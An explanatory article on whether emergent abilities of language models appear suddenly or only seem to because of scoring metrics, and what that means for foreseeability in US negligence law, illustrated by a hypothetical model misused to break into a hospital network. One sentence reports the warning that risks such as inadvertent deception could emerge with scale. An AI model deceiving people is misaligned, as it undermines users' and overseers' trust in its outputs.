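# Emergent AI abilities and legal foreseeability: which measure of capability matters in a negligence case

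## What is the dispute about, and why does foreseeability matter?

An emergent ability of an AI language model is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether such abilities really appear suddenly, or only seem to because the scoring methods give credit only for a perfect answer. The dispute matters to lawyers because negligence law (the part of civil law that makes careless people pay for the injuries they cause) generally holds a defendant liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen. A developer sued over its model might argue that nobody could have foreseen the ability. Whether that is a good defense depends on what counts as foreseeing an ability and on which measurement of the model one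 uses.

### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. In GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a token averages about 0.7 of a word. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and predicts each token from those before it. Pre-training loss is the model's average error in these predictions, so a lower loss means better prediction. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 2.30 if it was one in ten.

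Loss falls in a very regular way as developers build bigger models and train them on more text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that captures such a pattern, relating a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or its computing power. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues give the version that came out of a 2022 project called Chinchilla, which rests on more than 400 trained models:

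L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that are set during training) and D is the number of training tokens. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because human text is never fully predictable. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.04. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, it gives about 1.94, which means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 13% to a little over 14%. The change is small, and a developer can calculate it before paying to train the larger model.

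Researchers often plot results against training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. This is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure whether a model can do specific tasks, such as translating a contract or breaking into a server, which loss does not measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A graded metric gives credit for partial progress (how many digits of a sum are wrong, how many steps of a job the model finished), while an all-or-nothing metric counts only a fully correct answer or a completed task. Much of the scientific dispute is about which kind of metric to use. Benchmarks also become less informative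 as models improve. Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models score above 85–90% on exam-style tests that were hard a few years ago.

Post-training is the training a model receives after pre-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques. This makes pre-training loss a less reliable guide to what a finished model can do, since post-training can add abilities that the loss does not show.

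### What counts as emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the dispute's main terms in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, a change that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems".

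The first example is arithmetic with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as training computation rose by several orders of magnitude. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, also stayed low and then jumped, but at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

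The figures behind that jump come from OpenAI's researchers, who gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exactly correct answers. Wei and colleagues date the arrival of three-digit addition to the 13-billion-parameter model, which got fewer than one in ten of those problems right. The next size up, the full GPT-3, got 80.2% right, but it managed only 25–26% on four-digit sums and 9–10% on five-digit sums. So an ability can count as present even when the model fails nine times in ten. A scientist looking for the first signs of three-digit addition would pick the 13-billion-parameter model, but a court would care more about the harm threshold, the level of real-world success at which a capability can cause the injury in question, and might therefore pick a different model.

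In another of their examples, experts misjudged in print what a model would need to gain an ability. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell that a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a differently built model of similar size. A larger model with the same general design turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

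Wei and colleagues qualified their claim in several ways, and both plaintiffs and defendants could quote their paper. They pointed out that the threshold for an ability can vary between models. A PaLM version with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored near chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Post-training can move the threshold too. One team found that training on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, and another soon got similar behaviour from a model of 11 billion. Wei and colleagues also conceded that scoring only exact answers can hide steady improvement, an objection that others later pressed much harder, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation for emergence. They also warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, possibly including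 inadvertent deception and harmful content.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) still contrasts the general improvement that researchers expect from scaling laws with emergent capabilities that surprise even a system's designers.

The definition includes a failure of prediction, which makes it attractive in a legal argument. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, cites Wei and colleagues for the point that capabilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, and expects developers to plead that a harmful outcome was unforeseeable. Abungu argues that this plea should fail because developers choose designs that are hard to predict and should answer for that choice. But Wei and colleagues were writing about only one method of prediction, extending a curve from smaller models. A court asks whether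 a reasonable person would have recognised a risk, and that person could also use other evidence.

### The hospital case

Suppose a developer trains a series of models, each larger than the last. It tests the smaller ones on simulated network break-ins, in which a model must find a weak point, get in, obtain passwords, reach the important machines and then disable them. None of the smaller models has ever completed the task. Relying on that record, the developer releases the next, larger model to the public. A stranger with no connection to the company uses it to complete a break-in to a hospital's network. Staff lose access to patient records and drug charts, and the resulting delays and errors in treatment injure several patients, who sue the developer.

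The intruder needed complete success, which means finishing every step required to produce the real-world result. If a model had found the weak point but stalled at the passwords, the hospital would have kept running. The facts don't include how far the smaller models got before they stalled.

A case like this could happen. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and groups with links to states already use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a similar case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards, and a bad actor uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that existing law would make the company liable.

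### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

Negligence is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Each US state has its own version, made mostly by judges deciding cases. A plaintiff must prove five elements, which Abungu lists as duty of care, breach of duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk at the time, is relevant to duty, breach and proximate causation.

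Duty concerns whether the law required the developer to take care to avoid harming these patients, even though they never used the model and had no dealings with its maker. The judge decides this, and in most states foreseeability weighs heavily in the decision, though states differ on what exactly has to be foreseeable. Some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed foreseeability from the duty question and left it to the jury at the later stages. The disagreement goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), in which a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. Justice Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Justice Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability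 belongs with proximate cause. The difference matters to a developer because a ruling that it owed no duty ends the case before a jury weighs its conduct.

Breach means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk. The jury considers how likely an injury looked beforehand, how severe it could have been and what precautions the defendant could have taken. In the hospital case, the parties would argue about testing and safeguards, such as whether the developer should have tried the larger model on the break-in task before release or made it refuse such requests. The jury has to judge by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A developer may also raise a state-of-the-art defence, arguing that no one could have discovered or avoided the danger with the knowledge then available.

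Factual cause and injury do not require foresight, and both are ordinarily questions for the jury. To prove factual cause, the patients must show that they would have escaped harm if the developer had acted carefully. This would be harder if the intruder was skilled enough to succeed without the model. The injury in this case is physical and easy to show.

Proximate cause limits liability by excluding harms too remote from the risk that made the conduct careless. It too is usually a question for the jury, and the usual test is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. In the hospital case, a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the patients' injuries. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as an intervening cause, which cuts off the defendant's liability, if the defendant could not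 have foreseen it. They add that warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgements, tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. But they stress that the law is unsettled, with little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Lawyers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even where no one could predict the particular failure.

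### Smooth growth and predictable harm

Both sides in the hospital case would cite the research on emergence. The developer would argue that the larger model's success came without warning, because no smaller model had ever completed a break-in. The patients would answer that the smaller models had been improving all along and that the developer was tracking the wrong measure. Both sides would be treating the shape of a performance curve as if it settled what the developer could have known.

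Even when an AI ability grows smoothly, that growth may not provide a usable forecast. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were near chance, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

Growth can also be both abrupt and predictable, as when water boils suddenly at a known temperature. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a comparable result for small language models. Across 30 training runs with identical settings, an internal component formed before the ability that depends on it, typically by about 15% of the training run. The time at which the component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The method works only if researchers already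 know the ability's precursor, and the experiments covered only small models, so the hospital's patients could not rely on it for much. Some harms are foreseeable without any capability curve, if security experts have spent a year warning about them.

The hospital case therefore raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the ability to complete an intrusion grew smoothly from one model to the next. The second is whether anyone could have predicted, before the release, that the larger model would complete an intrusion and that patients would be harmed.

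## How can the choice of metric make steady improvement look like a jump?

An all-or-nothing metric can show a sudden jump in a model's ability where a graded metric, applied to the same answers, shows steady improvement. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that many reported jumps come from the scoring rather than from the models.

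*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but a coach who records only whether the athlete clears the hurdle will see a long run of failures and then, quite quickly, mostly successes.

### From loss to accuracy

The mathematical argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that within a family of models the loss on a task's answers falls as a power law, so that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same fraction:

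loss = (N / c)^α

Here N is again the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one has no floor. That suits a task such as addition, where only one answer is right and a good enough model can bring its loss on the digits close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument works for any smooth fall in loss.

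Since the loss on one token is −ln p, the probability of the correct token is p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the chance of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

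A graded metric could instead count the wrong tokens. The model gets each token wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average count is:

expected wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The graded metric in the paper is token edit distance, the number of substitutions, additions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The formula covers only the substitutions, so the true distance is slightly higher. For an answer of five tokens the two formulas give these results:

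| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Much of the early progress hardly affects accuracy. If each token is one digit, a model that guesses at random gets 4.5 of the five tokens wrong on average. When p reaches 0.5, the average is down to 2.5, nearly halfway to a perfect answer, but only 3% of answers are fully correct. After that, accuracy climbs much faster. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.3 percentage points to accuracy when p is 0.5 and about 3.3 when p is 0.9, although the average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.05 in both cases.

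Longer answers make the accuracy curve sharper. If a model's probability p of getting each token right is 0.8, it gets 80% of one-token answers right but only 33% of five-token answers. Miranda points out in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that even a one-token answer can produce a fairly sharp curve, because p is an exponential function of the loss.

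Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, even though they don't require long answers. The usual score is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. If a question has two options and the model's probability on the correct one rises from 45% to 55%, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score is more graded. In this case it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so it falls from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). If many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same model size, the average multiple-choice score jumps while the Brier score improves gradually.

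The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the metric as the first thing to check in any claim of emergence. It also describes how averaging over questions can mislead. If a model gets worse on easy questions while getting better on hard ones, its total score can stay flat and then rise suddenly. The results for each group of questions are easier to interpret.

### Where the formula is only approximate

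Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a one, for instance, may get the next digit wrong as a result. They defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

The formula for the average number of wrong tokens holds whether or not errors are independent, but the sharp bend in the accuracy curve depends heavily on how errors cluster. Suppose p is 0.8 and errors always occur together, so that every five-token answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Accuracy is then 80% instead of 33%, but the average number of wrong tokens is still one.

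The formula also uses the same p for every token, which Schaeffer and colleagues call empirically false. OpenAI reported that the full GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit sums right, which works out at about 93% per digit if the answer has three digits. At that rate, it should have got about 75% of four-digit sums right, roughly three times its actual score. Each digit seems to be harder to get right in a longer sum. So p^L explains why accuracy can rise sharply, but a developer couldn't rely on it alone to predict the score on a longer task.

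### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same answers by accuracy and by token edit distance. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply, while edit distance improved steadily. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

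Because the answers stayed the same, only the scoring could have changed the shape of the curve. But the comparison covered only four models, and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26. The 13-billion-parameter version, where Wei and colleagues placed the first jump in arithmetic, falls between those two and was not included. A smooth line through four points can't rule out an abrupt change in that gap.

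The second test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The paper calculated an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. The score divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a curve that stays flat and then jumps gets a high value. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence.

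A high emergence score only suggests that an ability is emergent, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also uses a list of emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand. Those abilities appeared under just four metrics, and over 92% appeared under either the multiple-choice score or exact string match, which requires the whole answer to match the correct text. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used each metric. If they used these two for most tasks, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

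A direct comparison on the LaMDA models is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and found no jump in its Brier score on the same tasks. They couldn't do the same for several other model families with reported jumps, including PaLM and Chinchilla, because those models were private.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the figure at a million. With that many combinations, a few could look emergent by chance alone.

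The third test went in the opposite direction, creating jumps in image models. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt jumps in such models. They ran three experiments:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, performance jumped.
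- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but the score jumped when they gave credit only for classifying a whole sequence correctly.
- They trained another kind of image network to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy again rose predictably, and again a jump appeared when the network had to get a whole set of digits right, such as six, eight or ten.

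These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that one created any particular jump reported in a language model. Finding that out requires rescoring that model's answers.

### When rare success looks like none

A test with too few questions can also hide progress. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, meaning the smallest difference a test can detect. A test of 100 questions measures accuracy only in steps of 1%. Suppose a small model has p = 0.2 on five-token answers. It will get about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it has a 97% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Several small models in a row could score zero while their real success rates were rising.

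To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and measured accuracy again. All four GPT-3 models, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size. In this case, the ability had seemed absent because the original test had too few problems, and it was detectable with more problems even under an all-or-nothing metric.

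Even when every trial in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero, and statisticians have a simple way to estimate how high it could be. If the true rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

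Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report that an operation has caused no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where a side effect that did not appear in a trial may still occur in patients.

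The same reasoning applies to the hospital case. The developer knows that none of its smaller models completed a simulated break-in, but this means little without the number of attempts. After 50 independent failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The developer might learn even less about other networks if all 50 attempts were on the same simulated network, because they would share whatever made that one hard to enter. The 6% is also only an upper limit, since a model that could never succeed would also fail all 50 times. The calculation applies only to the models the developer tested, not to the larger model it later released.

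Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to detect very rare successes without writing more questions. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it gets the answer right. If the first correct answer comes on the 2,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is one in 2,000. They usually stopped after one or two correct answers, and capped the number of attempts at around 100,000 to limit the computing required.

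Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones succeeded around once in 100,000 attempts. An ordinary test would have recorded these success rates as zero, but they rose steadily as the models grew. The method has trouble with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which can hide any small improvement. Lucky guesses can distort other tests too, so on a task where the model names a film from a string of emojis, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words, such as "It".

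### Jumps that a new metric does not remove

Hu and colleagues accept the argument about resolution but reject the one about metrics. They argue that people who care about exact answers want to know why exact-match scores suddenly rise, and that a smooth curve for another metric doesn't explain that.

Wei makes a similar reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

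Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in the five-token example, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 95%. For a user who needs the whole answer, the model becomes far more useful, whatever the graded metric shows. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this view. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people judge performance as all or nothing.

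Some evidence also suggests that their explanation is incomplete. The derivation assumes that loss on the particular task falls smoothly, but scaling laws describe average loss over a large body of text. A smooth average can hide an abrupt change on one task. Wei gives the example of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss curve itself bends sharply as models grow. He also shows BIG-Bench results in which several partial-credit metrics rise abruptly at the same model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that jumps on a broad exam-style benchmark persisted under the Brier score, the metric that had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results.

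Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes outside researchers with similar reservations. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic pointed to jumps that remain under continuous metrics or in single-step tasks. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during training.

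### What the paper does not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues write that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", but they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. They accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric. They also discuss two rival explanations. In one, the scaling law has a break, so that loss starts to fall at a different rate beyond a certain model size. In the other, models learn many separate small skills, and a task becomes possible only once a model has all the skills it requires.

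In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, they softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". An expert witness who quoted the preprint would be relying on the earlier, stronger claim.

The paper also doesn't show that developers can forecast every ability. Schaeffer and colleagues call improvement predictable mostly in the sense that scores follow a smooth curve once researchers have tested all the models. In the GPT-3 experiments, the largest model was already available, and they didn't use the smaller ones to forecast its score and then check the result. They recommend graded metrics as probably better for forecasting, and Schaeffer studied prediction in later work.

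Popular accounts have gone further than the paper. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". It quotes Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper's experiments on arithmetic, benchmark scores and small image models can't support such a broad prediction.

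## Can success on a task be predicted before the larger model exists?

A forecast must be made before anyone has tested the larger model. The forecaster predicts the larger model's score using only results from smaller models, then compares the prediction with the actual result. Researchers often simulate this with existing models by leaving out the largest ones when they fit the curve. An ability can improve smoothly and still be hard to forecast, because several curves may fit the smaller models' results equally well and diverge only at larger sizes.

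Small errors in a forecast also matter more on long tasks. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, its chance of getting all L tokens right is about exp(−Lℓ), which is the earlier formula p^L in another form. Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 0.04 per token and the larger model has a loss of 0.02. The developer would expect the model to get 82% of five-token answers right, and it would get 90%. For 100-token answers, the same error in the loss would lead the developer to expect about 2% when the true figure is about 14%.

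### Jumps that remain under graded metrics

Some abilities do not improve smoothly even under a graded metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested saved copies of each model on 12 sets of questions throughout training. On eight sets, scores improved from the beginning as pre-training loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. All three sizes of model began to improve at about the same loss.

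On the exam questions, the bend remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without any gain in knowledge, just by becoming less confident. If the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, a model that puts all its probability on one wrong option scores 2, while a model that spreads its probability equally scores 0.75.

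A developer who already knew the threshold could use scaling laws, which predict loss well, to work out which planned model should get below 2.2. But somebody has to train a model that passes the threshold to find it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four sets. A forecaster with only those 28 results could not have predicted where scores would start to rise. Another developer couldn't simply reuse the figure of 2.2 either, because it depends on the training text, the model design and how the text is divided into tokens.

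Luck during training can also decide whether a model acquires an ability. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, the models learned addition from examples up to 35 digits long and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly grew gradually with model size. Most studies train only one model at each size, so whether performance appears to rise smoothly or jump may depend on the seeds used.

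Exact-match scoring did not cause the split, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a graded metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They made 80 models from the 0.5-billion-parameter version, each time resetting its last layer to new random values and retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format, while the others scored 25% or more. The models' loss on the exam questions also fell into separate groups, but their overall training loss did not, so a developer watching only the overall loss couldn't have told which group its model was in.

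These experiments used small or partly retrained models, because training a very large model dozens of times would cost too much. Nobody knows how strong the effect is in the largest models. If it carries over to them, a forecast for an ability near its threshold should be a probability, such as a 30% chance that the next model will have it. In the addition experiments, successful runs first appeared at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeeded. A developer that trained a small model several times might therefore find an ability that it would miss with a single run.

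Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and tracked the words it produced. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words, with no matching change in the loss curve. Because this result comes from one tiny model at different moments in its training, we can infer little from it about jumps from one model size to the next.

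### How multiple-choice scoring hides the trend

On many benchmarks there is no dramatic jump, but the score still follows scale much less closely than loss does. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the regularity disappears. Schaeffer had also led the 2023 work on metrics. The new team took five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. They did this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a mark:

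1. The model gives the correct answer a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage makes no difference if the correlation depends only on the order of the scores. After the third stage, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score barely changed this, and converting the shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlations further. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correlations weakened in much the same order across most of the benchmarks and model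 families.

The regularity disappears at the third stage because the calculation now includes the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 2% to the correct answer, 1% to a tempting wrong answer and almost nothing to the other options. A larger model gives 10% to the correct answer, 15% to the tempting one and still almost nothing to the others. The probability of the correct answer has risen fivefold, but its share of the total across the options has fallen from 67% to 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well.

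Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But even when the correct option had the same probability in two cases, the probability on wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between wrong options changes the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

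A metric can make a curve smoother without making it easier to forecast. The Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, but it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. The team calculated the correlations from existing models, so they are not forecasts. The explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests. A model breaking into a hospital's network does not choose from a list of options, so any difficulty in forecasting its success must have other causes.

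### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts of average performance have done better. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first used a scaling law to predict the loss L of a planned model. A second formula then turned the loss into an average error rate across a set of tasks:

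average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to smaller models. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. The researchers predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using about a twentieth of the compute needed to train it.

Averaging made this easier, because a task that goes better than expected can offset one that goes worse. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that single tasks can be difficult to predict. They also chose the 17 tasks from a collection of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by ten percentage points. They therefore succeeded in predicting abilities that small models already showed. The developer in the hospital case had no such starting point, because none of its smaller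 models had completed a break-in.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines all 46 tasks individually. Only 18 (39%) closely followed the expected kind of curve. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as the models improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend. The 39% describes one set of tasks and models, so it isn't the probability that a particular forecast will succeed. Even a curve that closely fits existing results can give a bad forecast.

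The details of an experiment could change the trend on a single task. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that a second research project had also used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction as loss fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference was that the first project gave the models fewer answers to choose from. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Measuring loss on different text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The researchers acknowledge that better methods may overcome these problems.

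### Forecasting from very rare successes

Hu and colleagues' method of repeated attempts, which can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, also gives forecasters more to work with. If the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of model size, and a good enough model could bring it close to zero, the success rate should follow this formula:

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

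log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

Each small model with a measurable success rate supplies a point on the line, and extending the line gives a forecast for a larger model. Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of one with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting a single curve to each benchmark and also fitting a separate curve to each question:

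| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from a single curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (first set of training data) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code (second set) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Answering questions about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract gives only the best of these results, a forecast for writing code that missed by 0.05% of the true value. The forecast for the film task was about 19% too high, which is still good for an ability so rare that a test of 100 questions would usually record no successes. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the forecast, and because the researchers increased the training data in proportion, it needed about 2.6 times the compute.

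Other tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, which the models had to work out from four examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the straight line predicts, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve.

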